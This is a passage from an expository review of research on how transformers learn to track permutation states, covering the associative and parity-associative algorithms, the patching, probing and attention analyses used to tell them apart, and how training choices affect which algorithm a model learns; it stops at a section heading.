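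Li and colleagues suspect that the mechanism behind these representations is brittle and may rest on heuristics or memorised cases. On sequences longer than those in training, the models lose track of the exact state before its parity. In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Li attributes such failures to an over-reliance on heuristics. The weakness is more likely to lie in the version of comp that training finds than in starting with parity, since the rule for S3 given above also starts with parity and is exact at any length for which the model has enough layers.

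## What patching, probes and attention patterns reveal

These algorithms all give the same answers on sequences of the training length, so accuracy at that length does not distinguish them. They differ in how quickly the first update reaches the last position and what each position holds along the way. Li and colleagues measured both by intervening on the hidden representations of trained models and by training classifiers on those representations. They also examined the models' attention patterns.

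### Restoring part of a computation

Activation patching means running a model on one input while overwriting some of its hidden representations with those from another. Li and colleagues use pairs of inputs that differ only in the first update. The eight permutations from the earlier sections can serve as the clean input:

213, 132, 231, 321, 213, 312, 132, 231, with final state 132.

Changing the first update from 213 to 231 gives a corrupted input, whose final state is 123. Prefix patching then works as follows:

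1. Run the model on the clean input and save all its hidden representations. Call its answer y.
2. Run it on the corrupted input. Call its answer y′.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but at one layer l replace the representations at positions 0 to t with the saved clean ones. The later layers run as usual.
4. Measure how far the answer at the last position has moved from y′ back towards y, and repeat for every l and t.

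The measure is the normalized logit difference, or NLD. It starts from the logit difference LD = log p(y) − log p(y′), which is positive when the model prefers the clean answer, and compares three runs:

NLD = [LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)] / [LD(clean) − LD(corrupted)].

Suppose that on the clean input the model gives 132 a probability of 0.95 and 123 a probability of 0.01, and that these probabilities are swapped on the corrupted input. The logit differences are then 4.55 and −4.55. If the patched run gives 132 a probability of 0.90 and 123 a probability of 0.02, its logit difference is 3.81, and the normalized logit difference (NLD) is (3.81 + 4.55) / 9.11 = 0.92. The patch has restored nearly all of the preference for the clean answer, whereas a patch with no effect would give an NLD of 0.

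An NLD of 0.5 means that y and y′ are equally likely, but both may be unlikely. For example, the NLD is exactly 0.5 if the patched model assigns a probability of 0.02 to each of 132 and 123 and 0.90 to a third answer, 312.

Patching every position, including the last, always restores the clean answer, so the useful measurement is the shortest prefix that restores it at each layer. In the associative algorithm, this prefix grows from 1 position to 2, 4 and then 8. Before any layer has run, patching position 0 is enough. After layer 1, the first update has travelled only as far as position 1, so patching positions 0 and 1 is enough. After layer 2, the patch must reach position 3, because position 7 finishes at layer 3 by multiplying its own block with the one at position 3, and of these two only the block at position 3 includes the first update. After layer 3, the last position holds the finished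 state, so only a patch of the whole sequence works.

### Reading states and parities with linear probes

Patching traces the route of the first update but does not identify which quantity a position holds. To identify it, Li and colleagues trained two linear probes on the hidden representation at each layer, one to predict the state and one to predict the state's parity. They trained the probes on one set of sequences and tested them on another.

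A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum, so it can miss information that is present in another form. If a layer places the six states of S3 at the corners of a regular hexagon, with odd and even states alternating, a linear probe can identify every state because each corner is the furthest point in its own direction. But no straight line separates the three odd corners from the three even ones. A linear probe for parity would classify at most four of the six states correctly, even though the representation completely determines parity.

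The four algorithms lead to different expectations for sequences of T updates:

| Algorithm | How information moves | Shortest prefix that restores the clean answer | State probe at layer l | Parity probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Each layer applies one more update | Grows by one position per layer | Correct for about l of T positions | Rises with the state probe, or stays flat |
| Constant-depth (S3 only) | A few rounds of attention gather the whole sequence | The first position, then abruptly the whole sequence | Reaches 100% at a fixed layer | Reaches 100% at a fixed layer |
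| Associative | Each layer doubles the block | Doubles at each layer | Correct for about 2ˡ of T positions | Rises with the state probe, or stays flat |
| Parity-associative | Attention gathers parity early, while blocks of the complement double | Doubles if both final states have the same parity; otherwise soon becomes the whole sequence | Rises exponentially | Reaches 100% at a fixed early layer |

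The parity probe stays flat in the sequential and associative rows if the model arranges its states as in the hexagon. The fractions in the state column exclude states guessed correctly by chance, which happens one time in six in S3. With 100 updates, the associative algorithm has finished 16 positions by layer 4, and the sequential algorithm has finished five.

The split in the last row occurs because the parity-associative algorithm keeps parity and complement in separate registers. In the example, the clean state 132 is odd and has complement 2 in the pairing used in the previous section, while the corrupted state 123 is even and has complement 0. Suppose the patch comes after the last position has received the corrupted parity but before it has received the complement, and the remaining layers then deliver the clean complement. The model combines "even" with 2 and answers 312, which is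 wrong for both inputs. If the corrupted first update were 132 instead, the corrupted final state would be 321, which is odd like the clean one. The last position would already have the correct parity, and the same patch would restore the clean answer, 132.

### Two clusters of trained models

Li and colleagues found two clusters of models, in both S3 and S5. In one, the shortest effective prefix grows exponentially from layer to layer, as the associative algorithm requires. In the other, the patching results match the parity-associative row of the table. Runs that differed only in the order of the training data could end up in different clusters. Every model with the associative pattern under patching also had it in its probes, and no other model did. No model showed the single jump of the constant-depth algorithm or the linear growth of the sequential one, which needs far more than twelve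 layers.

The most direct evidence for a separate parity computation comes from sorting the input pairs by whether their final states have the same parity. In associative models, both groups give the same exponential curve. In parity-associative models, same-parity pairs also give that curve, but opposite-parity pairs give a pattern close to the constant-depth one. For these pairs, restoring a prefix produces an answer with the clean parity up to about layers 3 to 5. Beyond those layers, it produces an answer with the wrong parity, even where the patch still moves the prediction part of the way towards the clean state. Both groups are inputs to the same model, so differences between models, such as how well they were trained, cannot explain why the groups give different patterns.

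The state probes on S3 models, described in the previous section, place the parity computation slightly earlier, at about layer 2. The two figures need not conflict, because a probe detects parity as soon as it is linearly available at a position, whereas the patching result changes only when the last position no longer needs information from earlier positions to determine parity.

An accurate parity probe in an early layer would be weak evidence by itself that a model computes the full state. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) found transformers in which linear probes recover a state's quotient class, a coarse label such as its parity, but remain near chance within the class. Such a model never computes the rest of the state. The exponential curve for same-parity pairs shows that the models of Li and colleagues do compute it.

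In some associative models, parity is not linearly readable at any layer, and in others it becomes readable only at the last one. Li and colleagues projected the final-layer vectors of one S3 model of each kind into three dimensions. The odd and even states separate clearly in a GPT-2 model trained from random weights, but in the other model they remain mixed along the three directions of greatest variance, which account for only 41.8% of the variance. As the hexagon shows, a failed parity probe does not prove that parity is absent. The matching curves for same-parity and opposite-parity pairs are better evidence that these models do not compute parity before the state.

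Accuracy averaged over all positions can't show whether a model improves a little at every length or reaches 100% at short lengths first, so Li and colleagues trained probes on S3 sequences of separate lengths, from 5 to 100. In both kinds of model, deeper layers linearly encoded the states of longer sequences, and the length grew roughly exponentially with depth. The exact growth factor is hard to measure with only about a dozen layers, however. A model that merged three blocks at a time would also produce an exponential curve, but it would finish 100 updates in five layers instead of the seven needed when merging two at a time.

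### Deleting positions

Li and colleagues also tested removing information rather than restoring it. They replaced representations with a vector of zeros and measured how much of the model's preference for its original answer disappeared. In one version they deleted a suffix, meaning every position from t through the second-to-last. They kept the last position because it accumulates the information for the answer, and deleting it almost always ruins the prediction.

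In the eight-update example, the associative algorithm should need every position before layer 1. After layer 1, only position 6 can be deleted without harm. After layer 2, positions 4, 5 and 6 can all be deleted, but position 7 still needs the block at position 3. The deletable suffix therefore grows from zero positions to one, three and finally seven. Li and colleagues found exponentially growing suffixes of this kind in both types of model.

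Unlike prefix patching, deleting one position at a time tests whether the model depends on particular positions. In the example, all eight positions matter before layer 1. After layer 1 only positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 do, and after layer 2 only 3 and 7. A model that collected its blocks by averaging over many positions could show the same growth in prefix length, but it would not be expected to depend on a few evenly spaced positions. In the trained models, deleting any single position in the early layers had a large effect, and deeper in the network the important positions were further apart. In the final layers no single deletion mattered, except presumably that of the last position, which by then holds the answer.

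Zeros are not a neutral replacement, though. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other questions made almost no difference. Those values hardly varied between questions, so the zeros had removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on. There was no sign that this signal carried information about the particular question.

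The same thing could happen when one zeroes a whole position in a permutation model. A large effect may mean only that later layers depend on receiving a certain kind of vector there. The suffix results are safer because they rest on deletions that had no effect, which shows that the deleted positions weren't needed. The spacing of the important positions is also hard to explain by a constant signal, which would presumably matter equally at every position. Prefix patching avoids the problem because its replacements come from a real input that differs by a single update.

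### Parity heads and tree-shaped attention

Li and colleagues define a parity-head score to measure how strongly an attention head favours odd updates over even ones. The score is the percentage of sequence lengths at which the head's average attention to odd updates exceeds its average attention to even ones by more than a margin based on a confidence interval. The lengths range from 5 to 80 in S3 and from 5 to 50 in S5, and the reported scores are averages over 100 sequences.

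| Model | Three highest scores | Layers of these heads, counting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| S3, parity-associative | 90.1%, 86.4%, 67.1% | 1, 1, 0 |
| S3, associative | 3.3%, 3.0%, 2.0% | 0, 2, 11 |
| S5, parity-associative | 83.6%, 80.6%, 50.3% | 3, 3, 2 |
| S5, associative | 5.9%, 3.8%, 3.2% | 0, 0, 0 |

A head that ignored parity would rarely pass a test for a significant excess, so a score of a few percent indicates no preference. The result for the third head in the S5 parity-associative model is less certain because its score has a standard deviation of 22.4 percentage points. Some heads also specialise by location. In the S3 model, one head in layer 1 responds to odd updates near the middle of the sequence and another to odd updates near the end, so the model may spread the count of swaps over several heads.

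The heads lie in the first few layers, where the probes and the patching results also place the parity computation. But an attention weight measures only how much of a vector a head collects, and the layers after the head have to turn the collected vectors into a parity. Removing the heads would be a stronger test, because the model should start to get parity wrong if the heads do the counting.

Each model has at least two strong parity heads, and its parity computation might also survive the loss of any one of them. In a second experiment, Yavuz asked questions that need two facts in a row and overwrote 12 neurons so that the model answered with the intermediate fact instead of the final one. This worked for 28 combinations of model and question. In 17 of them, overwriting either of two non-overlapping subsets of the 12 neurons was enough to make the model favour the intermediate answer.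 Similar redundancy among the parity heads would be unsurprising.

For associative models, Li and colleagues drew the attention pattern as a graph, with an edge wherever one position attends strongly to another. An edge had to meet three conditions:

- The attention weight, taken from whichever head in the layer gives the highest value, is above 0.95.
- The source is among the three positions to which the receiving position attends most.
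- The receiving position is among the ten that attend most to the source.

Li and colleagues then kept only the part of the graph that leads to the last position in the last layer. For the three sequences they show, the result looks like a tree in which connected positions are further apart in later layers. It has redundant and crossing edges, which they attribute to several overlapping trees, each perhaps used for the prediction at a different position.

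The thresholds partly explain this appearance. In many networks, a branching pattern will result from a rule that allows at most three edges into each position and is applied backwards from a single endpoint. The widening gaps are more informative, because the associative algorithm requires them and the rule does not impose them. They also agree with the results of deleting single positions, which do not depend on attention thresholds.

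### The same routes with different multiplications

Li and colleagues describe their signatures as "necessary, but not sufficient" for the algorithms. A model that runs the associative algorithm must show exponential growth under patching, but a model could show the same growth while doing something else at each step. They say the actual mechanisms are probably more complex and depend on further features of the input.

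Patching shows when information has moved from one position to another, but not what the MLP does with two blocks once they have arrived. An MLP could look the product up in a table, follow each object separately, or multiply matrices that represent the permutations. The shortest effective prefix would double in all three cases. The prism in the S3 models doesn't show how the product is computed either.

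Research on smaller networks shows how hard it is to identify how an MLP multiplies two permutations, as the associative algorithm requires at each merge. Several groups have studied networks with one hidden layer that take two permutations of five objects and return their product. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that such a network converts each permutation into a matrix and multiplies the matrices, and they reported extracting these matrices from its activations.

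In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup and concluded instead that neurons sort permutations into cosets, sets such as "all permutations that send object 1 to place 5". Each of the two input permutations contributes a number to a neuron, and the numbers cancel when the product of the permutations belongs to the neuron's coset. Enough of these yes-or-no results identify the product. They argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their account equally well, including the effect of removing the relevant weights and a correlation between the network's outputs and a quantity computed from the matrices. They could not reproduce the remaining evidence.

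To decide between the accounts, Stander and colleagues tested interventions with specific predicted outcomes on 128 trained networks. If a neuron works by cancelling two contributions, reversing the sign of both should do no harm, but reversing only one should ruin accuracy. Mean accuracy was 100% when both were reversed and 0% when only one was. They also replaced the activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with the absolute value. This should make cancellation work better, because the neuron would then respond to any nonzero sum, not just a positive one. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which they say the matrix multiplication account does not predict.

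Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure in the weights that both earlier accounts had missed. The matrices are involved, but they act by rearranging a small fixed set of vectors, which also explains the cosets. To test this account, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. The program ran three times faster than checking every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and less for the rest. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

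These networks have one layer and only 14,400 possible inputs, whereas the S5 models of Li and colleagues have twelve layers and about 10²⁰⁸ possible inputs. Nobody has extracted a complete circuit from the larger models' weights.

More generally, such evidence may not single out one algorithm, because different algorithms can pass the same test on the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, the parity of two bits, with two hidden layers of three neurons. They found 85 parts of this network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per part. They also tested two different algorithms for XOR by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm and the corresponding neurons in the network,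 and both algorithms scored perfectly. Fewer than 2% of the networks in their main experiment had exactly one valid match between an algorithm and a set of neurons.

That result applies less strongly to the choice between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, because these categories are much broader than a list of logic gates. Many circuits might explain why a parity-associative model determines parity by layer 5, but all of them must be consistent with the fact that it does, which was measured on the complete model. The result applies fully to claims about individual steps, such as the operation that combines two complements.

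Yang (2026), in *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*, separates three claims about state tracking. Decoding a state from a hidden representation shows that the information is available. Changing the output by intervening on the representation shows that later layers can use it. Neither shows that an update changes the representation in a regular way, so that a rule learned from some examples predicts the result for new ones and still works when applied twice. Yang tested Qwen3-4B, a language model with 36 layers, on prompts that described containers being filled with coloured liquids. The state could be decoded, and interventions at layer 28 changed the model's answers, but Yang did not find a regular update rule. Linear rules (with a constant term) fitted at that layer missed the next representation by about half the distance it had moved, and none passed the test of two updates in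 a row. The same tests succeeded on artificial vectors built to follow the rules of S5, so they can detect a regular rule where one exists.

This failure does not count against the associative algorithm, because an MLP is not limited to linear rules. But Li and colleagues have only the first two kinds of evidence. They could obtain the third by replacing the representation of a block in the middle of the tree with one from another sequence. If the position holds only the block's product, the answer should stay the same whenever the two blocks have equal products, no matter how much their updates differ. When the products differ, the answer should be exactly the state that the replacement implies.

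The main argument for trusting the existing evidence is that several methods agree. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar standard, accepting an explanation when it passes many complementary tests, as one way to deal with the ambiguity they found. The methods used here have different weaknesses. Probes can detect information that the model never uses, zero vectors can disrupt a computation for irrelevant reasons, and attention graphs depend on thresholds. These errors are unlikely to all sort the same models into the same two groups and place parity in the same few layers by accident. The agreement is therefore good evidence for the order in which the models combine information and for a separate early parity computation in one group. It doesn't show how the models carry out the multiplication, because none of the methods examines how an MLP turns two blocks into one.

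## How the two algorithms differ during training and on longer sequences

After training, models of both kinds are almost always right on sequences of 100 updates, but the two kinds make different mistakes early in training and on longer sequences. Li and colleagues checked whether each answer gave the exact state and whether it had the right parity. If the correct state is 132, the answer 321 is wrong but has the right parity, because both permutations are odd.

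### Two learning curves

Li and colleagues followed two Pythia models in detail as they learned the S5 task, one for each algorithm. Both got short sequences right first, then longer ones as training went on. Dense supervision makes this possible, and the state after five updates takes fewer merges to compute than the state after 90.

In the model that ended with the associative algorithm, parity and state predictions improved together. This is expected, because a model that only multiplies blocks cannot compute the parity of a long product before it computes the product.

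The parity-associative model first learned the parity of the state over all 100 positions, and only then learned to predict the state itself. The layers of the finished model follow the same order, with parity first.

### Classifying a model after 10,000 steps

The two algorithms can be told apart early enough in training to save a lot of computation. Full training takes about 140,000 steps, or 20 epochs of about 7,000 steps each. Li and colleagues classified most of their models after 10,000 steps, when a model has seen each training sequence once or twice. They based the classification on how parity accuracy and state accuracy varied with sequence length. For example, a model that tracks parity correctly up to length 100 but the state only up to length 30 would count as parity-associative, while a model that tracks both only up to length 40 would count as associative. They gave a separate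 label to the models that fit neither pattern.

This shortcut let them compare many combinations of architecture, size, starting weights and data order, but the label only predicts which algorithm a model will learn. A model in the first phase has learned parity but not yet the complement. It might later compute the complement in some other way, or never compute it, like the transformers that Zhang and Li found stuck on a coarse version of the state. A slow learner labeled "neither" at 10,000 steps could still learn one of the two algorithms later.

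Liu and colleagues plotted ten training runs each for parity and S5. The runs differed widely, and accuracy sometimes fell as training continued. Their setup was different, so we can't infer from their results how often a model changes its pattern after step 10,000. A few wrong labels would matter little where nearly all runs of one type have the same label, but more where the split is close to even.

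### Where accuracy gives out

Li and colleagues found that both kinds of model stay accurate up to about the training length, after which their accuracy falls steeply. They call the length at which accuracy drops below 98% the cutoff length, and they measured it separately for state and parity. The two cutoffs are equal in associative models, but in parity-associative models the parity cutoff is much longer than the state cutoff.

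The parity cutoff can never be shorter than the state cutoff, because a correct state always has the correct parity. Of the 119 wrong answers to an S5 problem, 59 also have the right parity, so if a model's errors were random, its parity accuracy would be 98% when its state accuracy was about 96%. When accuracy falls steeply, state accuracy reaches 98% and 96% at nearly the same length, so the two cutoffs are close together. A wide gap requires errors that usually have the right parity. For example, a model that gets half of the states wrong but 98% of the parities right has the right parity in 96% of its wrong answers.

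The drop may come from the new positions in longer sequences. An attention head that has learned to look back 64 places from position 90 may not do so from position 110. Lack of depth is an unlikely cause, since a twelve-layer model has more layers than the associative algorithm needs. Unfamiliar products are not the cause either, since the product of any block is still one of the same 120 permutations.

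For parity-associative models, the gap between the cutoffs fits the suspicion of Li and colleagues that these models combine complements in a brittle way.

Models with the associative algorithm "tend to generalize better and converge faster", in the words of both an earlier preprint and the published version. The preprint called the parity cutoff "longer" than the state cutoff, and the published version calls it "much longer". The published introduction makes a more cautious claim about performance, that the choice of algorithm "sometimes" has a significant effect on long sequences.

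These differences are tentative because the paper's generalization curves come from four Pythia-160M models, one for each algorithm on S3 and on S5. Pretraining may also be a confounder. Pythia models that start from pretrained weights tend to learn the associative algorithm, while those that start from random weights tend not to, and pretrained weights might speed up learning regardless of the algorithm. The cleanest comparison would be between runs that differ only in the order of the training data.

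### Lengthening the sequences in stages

If models use parity to cope with long sequences, a model that starts training on short ones might not need it. Li and colleagues tested this idea with a length curriculum on S3. They trained GPT-2 models on only the first 10 updates of each sequence, then the first 25, then 50, and finally all 100, with a fixed number of epochs at each stage. They expected this curriculum to favour the associative algorithm.

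The curriculum had no obvious effect on which algorithm the models learned. Two of the five trials ended with the associative algorithm and three with the parity-associative one, and GPT-2 models trained without a curriculum also split about evenly. But five trials can rule out only a very strong effect. If the curriculum had raised the chance of the associative algorithm to 70%, about one in six sets of five trials would still produce two or fewer associative models.

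After training on sequences of 25 updates, all five models got both parity and state right, even though there are far too many sequences of that length to memorise. The models differed only when the length increased from 25 updates to 50, where the associative models generalised to the longer sequences and the parity-associative models did not.

So perfect accuracy on 25 updates doesn't show which algorithm a model will end up using. An experiment that stops at such lengths would miss the difference, and so would a classifier that relies on the model's errors there. Li and colleagues take the result as further evidence that models settle on an algorithm early. That may be right, but all five models might instead have shared one procedure for short sequences and diverged only when they had to extend it to longer ones, which takes six rounds of merging rather than five. Patching the models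 at the end of the 25-update stage could distinguish between these explanations.

### Totals that rarely occur in training

Computing parity by counting has its own weakness, which Liu and colleagues identified in 2022. They trained transformers to track the parity of random bits, half of them ones, and tested them on sequences with a different share of ones. Accuracy fell as the share moved away from one half. They proposed that the models count the ones and then look up whether the total is odd or even, so they fail on totals they have rarely seen. As this explanation predicts, when they sorted the test sequences by the number of ones, the failures occurred at the unfamiliar totals.

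This is plausible because extreme totals are rare in random bits. In 100 random bits, the total lies between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time, and it falls below 30 or above 70 in only about 32 of every million sequences. Training includes small totals at early positions, where the model also has to give an answer, but almost none at late positions, and it includes hardly any totals above 70. An MLP that has to store the remainder of every total separately, as in the construction by Liu and colleagues, therefore has little chance to learn the remainders for those totals.

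A recurrent network avoids the problem because it never needs the total. It flips one bit at each step, and each flip is the same operation however many came before. In the same tests, an LSTM (a standard recurrent network) kept perfect accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also tested longer sequences, where the transformers' accuracy dropped sharply but the LSTM's did not. Part of that drop came from position encodings the transformers had not seen in training. Shifting the positions at random during training, so that the model saw every position used in the test, improved accuracy but did not make it perfect. Removing position encodings had a similar effect.

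Although counting is fragile, it can keep working for a while past the training length if the new positions do not disrupt it, because totals grow slowly with length. It can then fail quite suddenly. Suppose that half of the updates are odd on average and that a model has learned all totals up to 70. The number of odd updates exceeds 70 in only about 3% of sequences of 120 updates, but in about 77% of sequences of 150. These are rough estimates for an idealised counter, not measurements of a trained model, but they suggest how the fragility of counting can be consistent with the later finding that parity survives longest in parity-associative models.

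One could test the two kinds of model without using longer sequences by giving each 100 updates, 85 of them odd. A parity-associative model that counts should start to get the parity, and therefore the state, wrong. An associative model should be less affected, because the products it has to multiply still resemble those in training.

### What later work adds about longer sequences

More recent experiments set a stricter standard than a 98% cutoff near the training length. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained GPT-2 models to predict automaton states on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 500. To pass, a model had to perform nearly as well on inputs more than twice the training length as on inputs within the training length. A model trained on 100 updates would therefore have to keep up its performance past 200, and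 either algorithm would fail if its performance dropped steeply soon after 100.

The usefulness of such a test also depends on which updates the task includes. In the task from *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), five entities exchange states in pairs, with 2 to 10 swaps in training and up to 80 in testing. Because every update is a swap, the parity of the rearrangement depends only on the number of updates. A model could get the parity right without reading which entities were involved, so comparing the cutoffs for parity and state would be weak evidence about its algorithm.

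Theory gives some reason to expect transformers to struggle on long sequences whichever algorithm they learn. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking tasks into four tiers. The lowest covers variables that keep their first value, and the next, called aperiodic, covers variables that later assignments can overwrite. Parity and the S3 word problem belong to the third tier, which corresponds to solvable systems, and S5 belongs only to the fourth. The paper proves that even some aperiodic problems fall outside the class on which researchers think transformers generalize to longer inputs. Failure on S3 beyond the training length would therefore be unsurprising, though the result does not prove that it must happen. The paper also proves that certain transformers can recognise exactly the languages in the solvable tier, so suitable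 weights can exist even if training does not find weights that work at every length.

The gap between transformers and recurrent networks has persisted in newer tests. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) rewrote permutation composition as code, with print statements that occasionally reveal the state. Linear recurrent networks designed to track state did very well, but transformers still failed. Writing out intermediate steps helps transformers, though more for some groups than others. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), the algebraic structure of the task determines how far beyond the training length a one-layer transformer's written-out reasoning extends. When that range is too short, further training on the model's own longer solutions can extend it.

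*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes an experiment on A5, the group of even permutations of five objects, in which a recurrent model was trained to predict a transformer's hidden representations one step ahead. The recurrent model kept working beyond the training length, even though the representations it learned from contained position information. This suggests that a transformer's difficulty with longer sequences comes more from how it computes the state than from how it stores it. However, these transformers had a training objective designed to make their representations predictable, so the same may not hold for models trained on state labels alone.

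## Which starting points and auxiliary tasks select each algorithm

According to Li and colleagues, a model's architecture, size, starting weights and the order of its training data together determine which algorithm it learns. But nobody can yet predict the algorithm from the data order, and the paper calls the choice "highly stochastic". Li and colleagues varied all four factors, with up to 12 data orders, and then added intermediate tasks to see whether they could steer which algorithm the models learned.

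| Starting weights | Intermediate task | GPT-2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Roughly even split | Mostly parity-associative |
| Pretrained on text | None | Roughly even split | Mostly associative |
| Random | Next-token prediction on topic documents | Associative | Associative |
| Random | Parity prediction | Parity-associative | Parity-associative |
| Pretrained on text | Parity prediction | Not reported | Parity-associative |

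GPT-2 with random weights gives the clearest comparison because it has no strong tendency of its own, and the two intermediate tasks push it in opposite directions.

### What the starting point decides

Pretraining on text makes no visible difference to which algorithm GPT-2 tends to learn, but it reverses Pythia's tendency. A pretrained model of a given size always starts from the same weights, so the even split between algorithms among pretrained GPT-2 models must come from the data order. Models trained from scratch also vary in their random starting weights, so either the weights or the data order could determine which algorithm they learn.

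Li and colleagues have not identified any property of a data order that favours one algorithm. Researchers could look for one by taking two orders that lead to different algorithms and switching from one to the other partway through training. If switching after 500 steps changes which algorithm the model learns, but switching after 2,000 does not, the algorithm is determined between those points, and the search can focus on those batches.

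Twelve runs give only a rough estimate of a proportion. If six of the twelve learn the associative algorithm, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 21% to 79%. Even twelve out of twelve would be compatible with a true rate of 78%. This uncertainty matters most for the claim that size has little effect. The proportions vary little between sizes, which rules out a strong effect, but a moderate one could easily go unnoticed.

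The breakdown by size also covers only the S3 task. MIT's account of the research suggests that fine-tuning much larger models, such as GPT-4.1, would probably give similar results, but that is a large extrapolation from small models.

Another weakness of the Pythia result is that it uses only one pretrained checkpoint at each size. The runs with different data orders repeat only the final training stage, so the tendency towards the associative algorithm might come from that checkpoint and not from text pretraining in general. The smaller Pythia models exist in ten independently pretrained versions, and repeating the final stage from each would test this. Starting from Pythia's public intermediate checkpoints would also show how much text a model needs before its tendency changes.

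The format of the task may also matter. When Li and colleagues wrote the S3 updates as English instructions, a pretrained Pythia model showed signs of the parity-associative algorithm, while one trained from scratch seemed to use the associative algorithm. This reverses the pattern in the table, but the comparison includes only one model of each kind.

### Differences between GPT-2 and Pythia

Li and colleagues name three architectural differences that might explain why the two families behave differently. They did not test any of them separately.

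**Position encoding.** GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's vector. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which rotate attention's query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, so that comparing them depends on the distance between the two tokens. This should suit the associative algorithm, which looks back a fixed distance at each layer, but rotary embeddings can't be enough to select it on their own, because Pythia models trained from scratch mostly learn the parity-associative algorithm. They might matter only once pretraining has produced attention heads that look back fixed distances.

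**The order of attention and the MLP.** In each GPT-2 layer, the MLP runs after attention and can use its output. In Pythia the two run in parallel on the same input, so the MLP can't use attention's output until the next layer. This changes how many layers the associative algorithm needs. If attention only fetches blocks, two at a time, and the MLP does all the multiplying, each merge takes two Pythia layers. The seven merges for 100 updates then take 14 layers instead of the seven counted earlier, which is more than the 12 layers in Pythia-160M.

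Pythia-160M models learn to track 100 updates, so they must depart from this scheme. They might merge three blocks at a time, which would take ten layers, or do part of the multiplication in attention. The parity-associative algorithm needs just as many merges, so the shortage of layers does not obviously favour either algorithm.

GPT-2 uses the same embedding vectors to read tokens and to score possible outputs, while Pythia uses separate ones. In the word problem, the permutation 213 can be an update or a state. If the same token stands for both, GPT-2 has to use one vector for both roles. It is hard to say which algorithm this would favour.

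Testing these differences would take fairly little compute for models trained from scratch. Three features with two options each give eight architectures, and training each on twelve data orders makes 96 runs. If each run is stopped and classified after 10,000 steps, the total is 960,000 steps, about as many as seven complete training runs. Finding out why text pretraining changes Pythia but not GPT-2 would take much more compute, because each variant would need its own pretraining.

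The pretraining text could also be responsible. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which contains source code and mathematics, whereas the standard GPT-2 weights were trained on web pages. If Li and colleagues started from those weights, their pretrained models differ in corpus as well as architecture.

There is evidence that such differences in pretraining data affect performance on formal tasks. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) varied the share of code in pretraining, then fine-tuned the models on tests of compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. More code improved results on arithmetic and on tasks with formally structured output, such as translating sentences into logical expressions, but it could harm performance on purely linguistic and factual tasks. The experiments measured performance, not the algorithms the models used, so they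 show only that the corpus is a plausible influence on which algorithm a model learns.

### Predicting the next token in topic documents

Ordinary text has too many features to tell which ones influenced Pythia. Li and colleagues therefore replaced it with artificial documents whose only words are the six permutations in S3. They trained randomly initialized models to predict the next token in these documents, then trained them on state tracking in the usual way.

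A topic model generated the documents. It has four topics, each with its own probabilities for the six tokens, and it writes a document of 100 tokens as follows:

1. Draw the proportions of the four topics from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions, with α = 0.3.
2. For each token, pick a topic according to those proportions.
3. Pick the token according to that topic's probabilities.

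A low α makes most documents draw most of their tokens from one or two topics. With α = 0.3, two tokens from the same document come from the same topic 59% of the time, compared with 25% if every document mixed the topics equally. Similarly, setting a second parameter, β, to 0.1 means that one or two tokens usually dominate each topic.

This task doesn't involve composition, so the model can't learn from it that 321 followed by 132 has a product. The topic model picks each token without regard to its neighbours, so shuffling a document doesn't change its probability. The best possible prediction therefore depends only on how often each of the six tokens has appeared so far. If a document begins 321, 321, 132, 321, it probably draws heavily on a topic in which 321 and 132 are common, so 321 is a good guess for the next token.

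Every model trained on these documents later learned the associative algorithm. When trained from scratch, Pythia models tend not to learn it, and GPT-2 models split evenly. If each GPT-2 run still had an even chance of learning it, even five associative models in a row would have only a 1 in 32 chance of occurring.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second set of topics, and both GPT-2 and Pythia again learned the associative algorithm. Li and colleagues conclude that topic modelling leads models to learn this algorithm whatever the topic distribution, though two sets are a small sample.

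### What random documents rule out

The topic stage also gives a model extra training steps and exposure to the six tokens and to 100-token documents, any of which might affect which algorithm it later learns. To check, Li and colleagues first trained models to predict the next token in documents of the same length where all six tokens were equally likely at every position. These models later learned the two algorithms in the same proportions as models trained without an extra stage.

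That makes familiarity with the tokens and format alone an unlikely explanation. However, the test might miss a modest effect. If random documents raised the share of associative models from a half to three quarters, we would expect nine such models in twelve runs, but nine or more would also occur about 7% of the time if the share stayed at a half.

Random documents also differ from topic documents in more than one way. In a random document, the best prediction always gives each token a probability of one sixth, so there is almost nothing to learn. In topic documents, a model can improve its predictions by learning which tokens are common, working out the document's topics, and using earlier tokens at all. The control shows that some feature of this kind matters, but not which one.

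### Training on parity first

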